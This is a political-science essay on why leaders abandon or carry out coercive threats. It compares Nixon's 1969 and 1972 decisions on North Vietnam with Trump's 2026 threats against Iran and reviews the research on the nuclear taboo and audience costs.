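In a 1985 interview with Time, Nixon gave a moral reason. He said he had considered using nuclear weapons four times as president, once to end the Vietnam War, and had rejected both that option and bombing the dikes because the targets were not military. This is close to the principle at the core of Tannenwald's taboo. But Nixon was speaking publicly as a former president with a reputation to repair, and his private remarks from 1972 are better evidence of what he thought at the time. Kissinger publicly denied that the government had ever considered using nuclear weapons in a concrete crisis, which is hard to reconcile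 with the tape.

### Where the explanation falls short

In 1969 Nixon dropped all of Duck Hook, including the mines and conventional bombs, which no taboo covered and which he used in 1972. So the nuclear taboo can explain at most why he did not adopt the nuclear options. A former member of Kissinger's staff, whom Tannenwald cites, recalled that the attack was narrowly defeated mainly because Nixon was unsure it would work militarily. Another staff member, Lawrence Lynn, had written a scathing critique arguing that the blockade would fail. Both points support the calculation view.

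The taboo might still have had an indirect effect. If Nixon felt he could not use nuclear weapons to close the passes and the railways to China, he was left with a conventional attack that his own staff did not promise would succeed. That could have made the operation less attractive, though no document shows him reasoning this way.

How much the taboo explains also depends on what we count as part of it. Burr and Kimball include leaders' understanding that nuclear destruction would be out of proportion to their limited aims, which is the only clearly moral element. They also include the danger of a world war with the Soviet Union, the need to consider opinion among allies, in Congress and in the bureaucracy, and doubts about whether the weapons would be useful. Under this definition, a president who decided against a nuclear strike because a mountain pass made a poor target would be obeying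 the taboo. The definition overlaps so much with the other two explanations that almost any decision not to use the bomb would count as evidence for the taboo.

Tannenwald separates the belief that nuclear use is wrong from the fear of escalation and from the wish to preserve a useful tradition. But she also argues that the taboo made escalation look more dangerous. If everyone had regarded a small nuclear bomb as just another weapon, leaders would have worried less about how Moscow or Beijing would react to one. This is plausible, but it means we can't subtract the practical reasons and call what is left the taboo.

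Official papers may also leave out moral reasons. In 1966 four scientists, including the physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, studied tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia for the Defense Department. They concluded that using the weapons would bring no decisive military advantage and would do great harm if the enemy replied in kind. They also thought such weapons morally objectionable, but they made military arguments because they expected planners to take those more seriously. Weinberg later said his own objections were ethical and political. A historian who counts the reasons given in government documents will probably undercount the moral ones.

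### What the public would accept

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, tried to measure the nuclear taboo by experiment. A true taboo should not weaken much when breaking it becomes more useful, as Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011) explains. The researchers asked Americans to imagine that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria, which the United States could attack with either conventional or nuclear missiles. Both attacks would kill the same number of civilians, but the odds of success varied between groups of respondents. When each attack had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, fewer than one in five people preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional attack had only a 45% chance, about half did.

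The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Most of those who still preferred conventional missiles were worried about setting a dangerous precedent, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011). That worry is practical, but it depends on the norm, because using nuclear weapons sets a precedent only if other countries don't already use them. George Ball, Johnson's undersecretary of state, similarly warned in a 1964 memo that if Americans used even one nuclear weapon, they would free the Soviet Union from the inhibitions that world opinion had imposed on it.

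Later surveys found support for nuclear use by other countries too. In experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, people were no less supportive when an ally or partner carried out the attack than when their own government did. Between 37% and 54% supported it. An American policy paper of 1950 had expected foreigners to condemn an American nuclear attack more than Americans would (Schwartz 2024). None of the imagined targets in the experiments had nuclear weapons, and neither did North Vietnam, but North Vietnam's allies did.

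Other scholars doubt that such surveys reveal much about real decisions. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and lack real political stakes. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review essay in the journal *International Organization*, calls this work theoretically problematic, though it accepts that the evidence is impressive. Respondents also don't have to give the order or live with it afterwards, and they have not heard the briefings that leaders receive. Two weeks after taking office in 1961, McNamara heard the Air Force's plan for an all-out first strike on the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and China, and was horrified.

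Lawyers, Guns & Money suggests that politicians are more averse to nuclear weapons than voters are, because almost nobody in Washington talked seriously about using them in a preventive war against Iran. But Burr and Kimball cite Hersh's report that in 2006 the White House insisted on including a nuclear device in its plans to bomb an Iranian enrichment plant, until military leaders talked it out of this. According to Hersh, the generals pointed to gaps in intelligence and to the political, military and economic consequences. Those are practical arguments, although the generals, like the scientists of 1966, may have chosen them to suit their audience.

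If Nixon held back because he feared the public, the relevant evidence is what Americans thought then, not what they told researchers four decades later. In Harris polls before and after North Vietnam's Tet offensive of early 1968, about 25% favoured using atomic ground weapons in Vietnam and 55% were opposed. Support reached 42% on another question but never a majority, so Nixon had good reason to expect an outcry.

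## Leaders who dropped some threats and carried out others

A good explanation of why leaders drop threats should also help predict when they carry them out. Two American presidents each did both against the same enemy. Nixon shelved a plan to bomb North Vietnam in 1969 and ordered a very similar attack in 1972. Donald Trump repeatedly threatened Iran's power plants and bridges in 2026. He called off the largest attacks but carried out smaller ones, sometimes within hours of announcing them.

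Nixon's choices are much better documented than Trump's. Historians have Nixon's tapes, the minutes of his meetings and his chief of staff's diary, but they have to infer Trump's motives from public statements and from what unnamed officials told reporters.

### What Nixon did in 1972

On 3 November 1969, two days after his deadline lapsed, Nixon warned Hanoi in his "silent majority" speech that he would take "strong and effective measures" if increased enemy action endangered the remaining American forces. He called this a statement of policy, not a threat, but in Schelling's terms it was a deterrent threat. Unlike the earlier threat, it required Hanoi only to refrain from escalating.

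On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam sent its regular army into the South with tanks and heavy artillery. Nixon resumed heavy bombing of the North in April, and on 8 May he announced that the Navy was mining Haiphong and the other ports. Navy aircraft laid the first mines within minutes and set them to arm three days later, so that foreign ships could leave. The Linebacker air campaign followed and lasted until late October. Its targets included the railways to China, bridges, power stations and fuel stores.

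Most of these targets had been on the Duck Hook list, but Nixon left out the planned attack on the levees and did not pause every few days for Hanoi to respond. He also asked for less. In 1969 he had wanted North Vietnam to withdraw its army from the South. On 8 May 1972 he asked for a ceasefire and the return of American prisoners, after which American forces would leave within four months.

The second campaign came closer to carrying out an ultimatum. In October Kissinger and Le Duc Tho had agreed on a draft peace settlement, but Thieu objected to it and Nixon asked for changes. The talks broke down on 13 December. By many accounts, Nixon then gave Hanoi 72 hours to return to serious negotiations. B-52s bombed the Hanoi and Haiphong areas from 18 to 29 December, with a break on Christmas Day. North Vietnam counted more than 1,600 civilian dead, and the United States lost 15 B-52s. The two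 sides signed an agreement on 27 January 1973 that differed little from the October draft and let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South.

### What had changed since 1969

| | Autumn 1969 | May 1972 | December 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American troops in South Vietnam | About 500,000 | About 69,000 | About 24,000 |
| Moscow and Beijing | Moscow would not press Hanoi; Washington had almost no dealings with Beijing | Nixon had visited Beijing in February and was due in Moscow on 22 May | Both still wanted better relations with Washington |
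| Hanoi's way of fighting | Mostly small units, and the fighting had slackened | An invasion with tanks, which needed fuel | The invasion had stalled and a draft settlement existed |
| American public | Large protests, and approval for gradual withdrawal | Majority approval for the mining in polls | Nixon re-elected in November; his approval fell after the bombing |
| Laird's advice | Against | Against | Against |

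The calculation view depends mainly on how Hanoi was fighting. Closing the ports would hardly have hurt small units that lived partly off the countryside, but an army with tanks needed a steady supply of fuel and ammunition. The weather in May was also better than the planners had expected for November 1969, and bombing had become more accurate. Laser-guided bombs brought down bridges that had survived years of attacks.

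Doing nothing had also become much more dangerous. In the threat game, punishing harms the threatener by 4 and the land is worth 10, so punishing after a refusal makes sense only if it has more than a 40% chance of winning the land. If the land is worth 30, a one-in-seven chance is enough. In 1969 Nixon could hold back and still hope that Vietnamization would work. In May 1972 he might have lost South Vietnam six months before an election, so he could reasonably order a bombing campaign that was much less likely to work.

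Relations with Moscow and Beijing also affected how risky the bombing was. The Duck Hook planners had feared a clash with the Soviet Union, but by 1972 the Soviet leaders had a summit and an arms treaty to lose. Nixon ordered the mining even though he thought they might cancel the summit over it, and they received him in Moscow two weeks later.

The view that others held Nixon back depends on the number of troops and the mood at home. Nearly 12,000 American servicemen died in the war in 1969, and fewer than 800 in 1972. By 1972 Hanoi had also supplied the provocation that was missing in 1969. In 1969 Nixon feared that he could not hold the country together through a campaign of six to eight months. The Linebacker bombing campaign lasted more than five months, and he won 49 states two weeks after it ended.

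Cabinet opposition cannot explain why Nixon dropped his threat in 1969 but acted in 1972, because it hardly changed. Laird, still defence secretary in 1972, argued against the mining and the December bombing, and Rogers was lukewarm about the mining.

In May 1972 the other conditions all changed together, so the comparison with 1969 cannot show which mattered most. The December bombing helps a little to separate them. Military necessity explains it less well than it explains the mining, because the invasion had stalled by then and Nixon was fighting for small changes to a text that both sides had nearly accepted. But the political timing was good, since he had just won re-election, Congress was away until 3 January, and he could finish well within the three months for which Laird had once expected the public to support him. On 2 January House Democrats voted 154 to 75 in their caucus to cut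 off funds for the war once the troops and prisoners were safe. However, Nixon also bombed to show Thieu that the United States would enforce the agreement.

Revulsion cannot explain why Nixon used mines and conventional bombs in 1972 but not in 1969, since there is no sign that he found them repugnant in either year. He did not use nuclear weapons or deliberately attack the dikes in either year, even though he had more to lose in 1972. We would expect this if he could not bring himself to order such attacks or get others to accept them. But the evidence is weak, because conventional bombs had become more useful by 1972 and he had less need of anything worse.

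Nixon dropped the threat meant to extract a concession and carried out the one meant to prevent an attack. An invasion makes holding back more dangerous and gives the public a reason to support retaliation, whereas an ignored deadline leaves things as they were.

### Trump's ultimatum over the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage that carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Trump, like Nixon, therefore made his threats during a war. Solomon's *Trump delays energy strikes, but Iran's infrastructure is already battered* describes how American and Israeli strikes had hit fuel depots in Tehran, the South Pars gas field and desalination plants before Trump first postponed the energy strikes he had threatened.

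On 21 March Trump announced that unless Iran fully reopened the strait within 48 hours, the United States would "hit and obliterate" its power plants, starting with the biggest. Unlike Nixon's ultimatum of 1969, this one named the punishment. About 12 hours before the deadline he postponed the strikes for five days, citing productive talks. On 26 March he gave Iran ten more days, until 6 April, and said its government had asked for the pause. The Associated Press reported that on 30 March he extended the threat to oil wells, possibly desalination plants, and Kharg Island, where Iran's oil infrastructure is concentrated.

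Some of the threatened punishment came before the deadline. On 2 April Trump posted footage of the destruction of Iran's tallest bridge, between Tehran and Karaj, and promised more. According to JNS's *Trump vows more Iran strikes after bridge attack* (2026), he wrote the next day, "Bridges next, then Electric Power Plants!" On Easter Sunday, 5 April, he moved the deadline again, to 8 p.m. on Tuesday 7 April.

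That morning Trump wrote that "a whole civilization will die tonight", adding that he did not want this but that it probably would happen. Less than two hours before the deadline, he suspended the attack for two weeks on condition that Iran reopen the strait. Iran accepted a ceasefire mediated by Pakistan and said ships could pass for two weeks under the management of its armed forces. Trump called a ten-point Iranian peace plan "workable". By the classification used for the other cases, the ultimatum of 21 March ended as a trade for a partial concession, after three postponements.

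### From the ceasefire to the cancelled attack of August

Trump made similar threats through the spring and summer, and several times he followed them with force.

- **21 April.** With the ceasefire about to expire, he said "I expect to be bombing", according to The National's *Trump's Iran U-turns feed 'Taco' narrative* (2026). Within hours he extended it indefinitely at Pakistan's request, but kept the naval blockade of Iran that he had imposed a week earlier. American forces struck Iranian targets again in early May.
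- **17–18 May.** He warned that there would be "nothing left" of Iran unless it moved fast. The next day he said he had put off a major attack planned for 19 May because Gulf leaders and Iran had asked him to. By 27 May American strikes had resumed.
- **10–11 June.** He warned that the United States would hit Iran very hard if it did not complete a deal, and hours later American forces struck for a second night, as RFE/RL's *Hours After Trump Warning, US Resumes Air Strikes On Iran* recounts. On 11 June he promised another hard blow that night and the later seizure of Kharg Island. He cancelled the strikes the same day, citing progress in the talks. On 17 June he signed an interim agreement that provided for an end to hostilities, the reopening of the strait and 60 days of negotiations.
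- **July.** After Iranian attacks on ships in the strait, he declared the ceasefire over and threatened to "hit them hard tonight". According to RFE/RL's *US Strikes Targets In Iran Hours After Trump Vows To Hit 'Hard'*, American forces attacked within hours. From 11 July they struck on 13 consecutive days, and he reimposed the blockade, which had lapsed in June.
- **31 July – 1 August.** He told his cabinet that American forces would be hitting Iran very hard, and then cancelled what he called the biggest attack since the Second World War.

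Trump came closest to carrying out his threat against infrastructure during the July campaign. In the middle of the month he told Fox News that all of Iran's power plants and bridges would be hit the following week unless Iran negotiated, according to Naharnet's *Trump threatens to hit Iran power plants next week if no deal* (2026). American aircraft damaged at least six bridges within days. The Western Journal's *U.S. Hammers Iran with 'Major' Attacks During Trump's Primetime Address* (2026) quotes an Iranian ministry that also complained of attacks on electricity supply facilities in the south. But the Americans did not destroy Iran's power plants or all its bridges, so Trump carried out only part of the threat. On 23 July he said he was considering a "massive attack", and by 27 July he had paused the strikes for talks.

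Fishel (2026), in *7 times Trump said he'd launch devastating strikes on Iran* (ABC News, 3 August), counted seven reversals. The first three, on 23 March, 26 March and 7 April, belong to a single ultimatum with a moving deadline, so the list contains five separate threats. Adding the cancelled attack of 11 June, which the list omits, makes six. The list also leaves out the strikes of 10 June and early July, which Trump announced and then ordered, because it covers only devastating attacks that he did not launch. Trump tended to carry out limited threats and drop very large ones, which a count of dropped threats alone would not show.

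### October to December

The cancellation of 1 August did not end the fighting either. On 1 September American forces struck Iran again. Iran retaliated, defying Trump's warning that he could hit it "much harder" (Cohen, Tawfeeq and colleagues, 2026, *Iran retaliates after US strikes, defying Trump’s warning*). In late September Trump rejected an Iranian offer to reopen the strait within seven days if the United States met certain conditions.

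In early October the Pentagon told its Middle East command to finish preparing for major combat. The expected targets were energy facilities, infrastructure and nuclear sites, according to Axios' *Trump rules out Iran strikes before midterms* (2026). On 8 October Trump announced that the United States would not attack Iran before the congressional elections of 3 November. On 25 October, when journalists suspected an attack was near, he told them there would be no strike that day.

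Trump did not attack after the election either. On 9 November he said that the Gulf states preferred the status quo and that escalation seemed "quite unlikely", according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 256*. Ten days later he said he would wait to see what happened after the new year began. On 22 November he told a Fox News reporter that he was inclined to resume strikes after the new year if there was no deal, according to JNS's *Trump signals renewed Iran strikes after New Year if no deal reached* (2026). In early December he still had not ordered an attack or set a date for deciding.

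*Trump repeatedly backed out of Iran strikes despite Israeli military preparations* (Weiss, 2026) summarizes an Israeli television report that Israel prepared for an American attack several times that autumn, but Trump withheld the order. Such preparations are only weak evidence that a threat is not a bluff.

### Why Trump held back

Unlike North Vietnam, Iran could threaten to retaliate in kind. In March its Revolutionary Guards said they would attack Israeli power plants and those supplying American bases in the Gulf if Trump struck Iran's. Iran could do more harm with fewer missiles, because the Gulf states were very exposed to such an attack and Iran's own grid was harder to disable. Bahrain and Qatar, for example, get all their water from desalination plants that run on electricity (Lubell, Cornwell and Ali, 2026, *Trump Postpones Iran Power Plant Threat as Hormuz Crisis Hangs in Balance*).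 Esfandyar Batmanghelidj, an economist quoted by Solomon, noted that Iran had nearly 500 power plants to Israel's 50, and that Iran's largest supplied just 4% of its capacity.

AsiaOne's *Gulf warnings and fears of miscalculation preceded Trump's pause in Iran showdown* is the most direct evidence that this influenced Trump. Three unnamed regional sources said Gulf governments had warned him that Iran would answer attacks on its power plants by striking Gulf energy and desalination plants. Two others said Iran had sent those governments a similar warning. The White House replied only that Trump was close to achieving his objectives and in close contact with his partners.

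Iran's later conduct made the warning more believable. When American aircraft hit bridges in July, Iran fired missiles at Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait. Its attacks during that campaign killed at least four American soldiers and damaged critical infrastructure in the Gulf, according to The Intelligencer's *Bridges and infrastructure hit as US struck deeper inside Iran* (2026). Trump accepted retaliation on that scale for nearly two weeks. He may have left the power grid standing because he expected much worse retaliation for destroying it. This would fit the calculation view and explain why he carried out small threats and dropped large ones.

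Trump gave most credit to his allies. In *Trump says Gulf leaders' input weighed heavily in decision to hold off* (Madhani and Magdy, 2026), he recalled asking the Saudi crown prince whether he wanted the August attack and being told that the Gulf states would much rather have a deal, "because you don't know where these attacks lead". Trump described this as a preference, not a refusal to let him use their bases, so it was not a veto. The Gulf leaders were arguing, much as Laird had in 1969, that the attack would turn out badly. They also gave Trump a dignified excuse. He said several times that Iran had asked him to wait, but Iranian state media denied any such request in August.

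Depleted munitions and high fuel prices were also reasons not to attack again. The war had used up many of the interceptor missiles that protect American bases and allies, which made Iranian retaliation harder to withstand. The fighting from February to April had also raised energy prices around the world. Citing the New York Times, IBTimes UK's *Trump Rules Out Iran Strikes Before Midterms* reported that some officials expected any new attack to spare refineries because Trump did not want petrol to become more expensive. On 25 October regular petrol cost an average of $4.29 a gallon in the United States, according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 240*. Fuel prices fit two explanations, because higher prices both hurt the economy and angered voters.

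Trump's behaviour after the election is a test of how much he feared the voters. His promise of 8 October mentioned the election, and officials were planning a short, intense attack for afterwards. If the election had been the main obstacle, he should have been ready to strike once it was over, but a month later he still had not struck. The promise may also have required little restraint, since the American build-up was not due to be complete until early November.

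Defenders of the electoral explanation can answer that Trump's party lost both houses of Congress, which may have made him more cautious still. In a survey by the Institute for Global Affairs, 44% of Americans said they were less likely to vote for a candidate who supported the war, and 13% said more likely. But fear of Congress does not easily explain the timing of his next decision. The new Democratic majorities would take over on 3 January, with more power to restrict money for the war, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January*. Nixon had bombed Hanoi before a hostile Congress returned. If Trump had badly wanted to strike and feared losing the means to do so, he would have had the same reason to act in December, but he put the decision off until January.

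Trump had also found an alternative to resuming strikes. By October the blockade was stopping most of Iran's oil exports, while American forces escorted tankers through the strait at night with their tracking systems off. With the help of pipelines, Gulf countries were exporting oil at nearly pre-war levels, according to Associated Press' *Trump says US will not resume military strikes on Iran* (2026). Overall shipping was still well below normal, and some tanker operators charged $1 million a day or more. Even so, these measures gave Trump a reason to wait, as Vietnamization had for Nixon, but they cannot explain his reversals in March and early April, before the blockade began.

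There is very little evidence that Trump found the punishment itself unacceptable. Deliberately attacking power plants is widely considered a war crime, as Gulf News' *Trump's shifting Iran war rhetoric, in his own words* notes. The UN secretary-general warned him about it, but Trump said he was "not at all" concerned. When a reporter asked on 6 April whether destroying infrastructure would punish ordinary Iranians, he answered that they "would be willing to suffer that in order to have freedom", according to PolitiFact's *Trump’s top 5 contradictions about the Iran war* (2026). He might have hidden some reluctance, since showing it would have weakened his threat. But his forces hit bridges in April and July, so any reluctance did not protect civilian infrastructure in general.

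### Whether the threats worked

Trump explained his reversals by repeatedly saying that his threats had led to progress in talks. On 31 July his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said Iran would "continue to pay" until it negotiated meaningfully. According to The National, his supporters see a president willing to apply maximum pressure while avoiding an unnecessary war.

Critics coined the label "Taco", short for "Trump always chickens out". In the Associated Press's *Iran déjà vu* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, calls Trump's approach erratic and says he was trying to get back to where things had stood in February. Fishel judged in August that the tactic had not worked so far. Other critics thought Trump might be hesitating because he recognized, without saying so, that military power alone would not make Iran back down.

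Trump's claim is strongest for April and June. Less than two hours before the April deadline, Iran accepted a ceasefire and promised to let ships through, and it signed the interim agreement six days after the threat to seize Kharg Island. But American forces had been bombing Iran in the days before both concessions, so we cannot tell how much the threats contributed. Iran's gains included a halt to the attacks and talks on its own plan. Neither arrangement lasted. Associated Press' *Trump frequently announces he’s halting strikes in Iran. But they keep happening* (2026) lists one pause after another that ended in new attacks.

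In May and August Trump called off his threats in return for talks or the promise of a deal, and fighting resumed within weeks. On 21 March he had demanded that Iran open the strait fully and without threat. On 2 August an Iranian spokesman said the strait would "in no way" return to its prewar status, and in early December tankers were still hitting mines there. The threats may have helped bring about two pauses in the fighting, but Iran never met the demand.

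### The cases compared

The table compares the main cases with the three explanations. "Thin" marks a judgement that rests mostly on public statements, later recollections or unnamed sources. For threats that leaders carried out, the entries show whether each explanation would have led us to expect that outcome.

| Case | How it ended | No longer worth carrying out | Others stood in the way | Punishment unacceptable in itself |
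|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev, Berlin, 1958–59 | Postponed, after a conference and an invitation to America | Fits; he told Ulbricht he lost nothing by waiting | Little sign | No sign |
| Khrushchev, Berlin, 1961 | Replaced by the Wall | Fits well; private records name the reasons | In part; his allies would not share the burden | No sign |
| Nixon, North Vietnam, 1969 | Replaced by a secret alert | In part; no paper shows him revising his estimate | Fits well; his chief of staff's diary records the fear of losing public support | At most for the nuclear options; thin |
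| Nixon, mining and bombing, May 1972 | Carried out | Expected; there was an invasion to stop | Expected; few American troops and a clear provocation | No obstacle to conventional bombing |
| Nixon, bombing of Hanoi, December 1972 | Carried out | Doubtful; he gained little in the final terms | Expected; election won and Congress away | No obstacle to conventional bombing |
| Obama, Syria, 2013 | Traded for most of the chemical weapons | Fits his own later account; thin | Fits the timing; British and congressional opposition | No sign |
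| Trump, Iran, March–April 2026 | Traded for a two-week ceasefire | Probably; Iran threatened Gulf power and water; thin | Gulf warnings, but no veto; thin | Contradicted by his public remarks; thin |
| Trump, Iran, power plants and bridges, July 2026 | Reduced to some bridges and other targets | Fits if he feared wider retaliation; thin | Reports that senior officials advised restraint; thin | Does not fit the attacks on bridges |
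| Trump, Iran, 1 August 2026 | Cancelled for a deal that did not follow | Probably; the same fear of retaliation; thin | Gulf requests, but no veto; thin | No sign |
| Trump, Iran, October–December 2026 | Postponed; undecided in early December | Fits; the blockade offered an alternative; thin | In part; the election passed and he still waited | No sign |

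## What leaders pay for dropping a threat

All of these leaders held back when they thought, or at least feared, that going ahead would hurt them more than backing down. Backing down can hurt a leader with his own public or with foreign governments that stop believing him, but scholars disagree about how much it usually does. If it hurts little, he can make a threat, see that the punishment would be a mistake, and stop, though a target who knows this has less reason to give in. If it hurts a lot, announcing the threat makes it harder for him to stop, and he may end up fighting over something that was not worth a fight.

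### How a public could bind its leader

Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each of two leaders can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, a penalty from the people who watched him make the threat. The penalty grows the longer the public confrontation lasts.

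In the threat game, punishing a refusal lost the threatener 4. Suppose the reputation he would lose by dropping the threat starts at 0 and grows by 1 for every week he repeats the threat in public. For the first three weeks he would rather drop it. In the fourth he is indifferent, and from the fifth he would rather punish, although the land is worth no more to him than before. A target who sees that its opponent has passed this point knows that the threat is real. But both leaders may pass it before either has learned how determined the other is, and then they fight.

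The audience cost is only the extra penalty a leader suffers for having made the threat and then dropped it. A government that lets a rival take an island may lose votes even if it never threatened anyone, and Fearon counted that loss separately. He expected the extra penalty to be largest for leaders who answer to voters, so he predicted that democracies would tend to get their way in crises.

### Asking the voters

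In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used survey experiments to test whether leaders lose public approval when they drop a threat. Americans read about a country that invaded a neighbour to take it over. The US president either stayed out or said that the United States would push the invaders back and then did not. The neighbour fell in both versions, so any difference in approval came from the empty threat. About a third of respondents disapproved of the president who stayed out, and about half disapproved of the one who made the threat, a gap of 16 percentage points. The gap was wider if he had escalated further before backing down.

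*Audience Costs Among the British Public* reports a similar experiment on 2,235 people in Britain. The penalty appeared there too, but its size varied with the circumstances.

Kertzer and Brutger (2016) pointed out in *Decomposing Audience Costs* that Tomz's comparison mixes two complaints. Some people dislike a president who breaks his word, and others dislike one who threatens war at all. To separate them, we also need a president who makes the threat and carries it out. Suppose 60 people in 100 approve of the president who stays out, 52 approve of the one who threatens and fights, and 40 approve of the one who threatens and backs down. Tomz's method would find a penalty of 20 points, of which 8 are for belligerence and only 12 for inconsistency.

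Only the inconsistency penalty can push a leader to carry out his threat. He incurs the belligerence penalty as soon as he makes the threat, and he can't undo it by fighting. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overstated how much people care about inconsistency. They also found that hawks mind a broken threat more, while doves object to the threat itself. A leader with dovish supporters may therefore please them by dropping the threat.

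A leader can also reduce the cost of backing down by explaining the decision. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz ran surveys like Tomz's in which the president sometimes gave a reason for backing down. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) reports their finding that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when the president can shape how the public sees the crisis, especially by pointing to new information. Levy, McKoy and colleagues confirmed this in 2015. They also found that the public punished a president who promised to intervene and then stayed out more than one who promised to stay out and then intervened.

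Even a general excuse can reduce the punishment. In the experiments in *Is There a Trump Effect*, people punished Trump and Obama alike for going back on a threat, whatever their own party, but punished them less if they said that backing down was in America's interest. Most leaders can make that claim. Trump said repeatedly in 2026 that talks were going well, and Obama could point to the Russian offer. In a September 2013 Pew Research Center poll, about two-thirds of Americans approved of Obama's decision to delay the strikes and try diplomacy.

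Even if the public would punish a leader heavily for backing down, the leader may still do it if fighting would be more unpopular, as Nixon feared a long bombing campaign would be. Tomz had not compared the two penalties, so Trager and Vavreck measured approval of the president after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011).

Surveys like these describe an imaginary crisis in a few sentences and state outright that the president broke his word. Snyder and Borghard doubt that real news coverage makes this so plain. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) argues that audiences care more about whether a leader seems competent than about the country's reputation. If so, a leader who made a foolish threat may do better to drop it than to make a second mistake by carrying it out.

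### Looking for the penalty in real crises

Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders prefer vague threats, so they seldom expose themselves to the penalty. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, had found no case in which a threat created a commitment that the threatener did not already have. Warnings of "grave consequences" were far more common than threats of a named military action. Nixon's threat of "measures of great consequence and force" was similarly vague.

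The Suez crisis is one of the few in which democratic leaders issued a clear ultimatum and then failed to enforce it. On 30 October 1956, Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to pull back from the Suez Canal, which Egypt had nationalized that summer, and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused. Britain and France bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars, and they accepted a ceasefire on 6 November.

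British prime minister Anthony Eden did not lose support for stopping the Suez operation in 1956. In early November, 44% of the British public thought military action was wrong and 37% thought it was right. A few days after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how he had handled the crisis. In December, 53% thought accepting the ceasefire had been right, and 34% would have continued the operation. Eden resigned in January because of his health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. His critics attacked him for using force or for lying to Parliament about Israel's part in the plan. The few critics who wanted him to continue had been hawks before the ultimatum.

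Britain and France carried out part of their threat, which might have protected their leaders from punishment for backing down. Snyder and Borghard reply that in audience-cost theory a token use of force should make the embarrassment worse, as it did in Tomz's surveys, and that nobody in Britain claimed the operation had fulfilled the ultimatum. A better reason for caution about this case is that Britain was divided from the start. People who opposed the ultimatum were unlikely to punish Eden for abandoning it, so Suez shows only that a reluctant public does not hold a leader to a threat.

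Voters punished Jimmy Carter over the Iran hostage crisis, but Snyder and Borghard conclude that the public was angry at a weak policy and would have been angry without his threats. Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran in November 1979, and at first Americans rallied to Carter. His approval rating rose from 32% to 61% within about a month, and 70% opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran put the hostages on trial. By March 1980, 60% wanted stronger action and 49% called his handling of the crisis a failure. Carter made his clearest military threats in April, after opinion had turned, and he lost the election that autumn.

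The Iran war of 2026 is similarly complicated. Trump's ultimatum of 21 March lacked the vague wording that usually protects leaders who back down, and his party did badly in November. But the polling on the war measured dislike of the war itself, and does not show that voters were angry because he had not destroyed Iran's power plants.

In a 2012 article, the historian Marc Trachtenberg reached much the same conclusion from older cases. The course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)* list the crises he examined, about a dozen between 1875 and 1962 that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. He argued that audience costs can work only if the other side understands that the democratic leader would find it hard to back down. In the Cuban missile crisis, the more sophisticated Soviet officials understood the pressures on Kennedy, but the Soviet leadership had ignored what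 they knew.

Scholars have interpreted the Fashoda crisis of 1898 in three ways. British and French forces had confronted each other on the upper Nile, and the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published the diplomatic correspondence. The outcry made even small concessions impossible. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz thinks Salisbury was tying his own hands and signalling this to France. Trachtenberg thinks Salisbury hoped that the facts would calm people down. Snyder and Borghard point out that the public was furious with France before he published anything. If Trachtenberg is right, a leader can lose the freedom to retreat by accident, which makes public opinion dangerous but not much use as a bargaining tool.

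Slantchev replied that part of Trachtenberg's criticism does not apply to audience cost theory. He holds that the theory does not predict whether democracies are better than other governments at generating audience costs, so showing that democratic leaders rarely use them does not refute it.

A deeper problem for measuring the penalty is that leaders who would lose a lot by backing down avoid doing so. Suppose that 100 threateners in the threat game meet a refusal. Half would lose 6 by backing down and half would lose 3, while punishing would lose each of them 4. Only the second half will back down, so a historian who measures their losses will find a penalty of 3, although the average for all 100 would be 4.5. Schultz called audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason.

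Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) tried to get round this in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* by building a mathematical model of repeated disputes and estimating which penalties would best explain countries' actual disputes. They found that a country with higher audience costs is more willing to start disputes, because it expects to stand firm and its opponent to back down. Yet they also calculate that larger audience costs would make the world more peaceful overall. These results depend on the model being roughly right about how governments reason, which Snyder and Borghard's case studies give some reason to doubt.

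### Secret threats and public ones

Nixon could drop his secret 1969 ultimatum to Hanoi without incurring an audience cost at home, because voters had never heard of it. The secrecy also meant that Hanoi could not treat the risk of such a cost as evidence that he was serious. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, add that voters need a free press to learn how a public threat turned out.

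Trump's threats in 2026 were very public, and he too dropped the largest of them. He had done something similar over trade. *Trade Rage* describes how, on 1 December, he put off a tariff increase until at least early March, and then on 25 February extended the deadline with no end date. A public deadline did not stop either him or Khrushchev from postponing. If publicity usually made it very hard for leaders to back down, Trump's record would be very strange. But two leaders are too few to show that publicity makes no difference, and Trump may have ordered some of the smaller strikes partly because he had announced them.

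### Whether foreign governments remember

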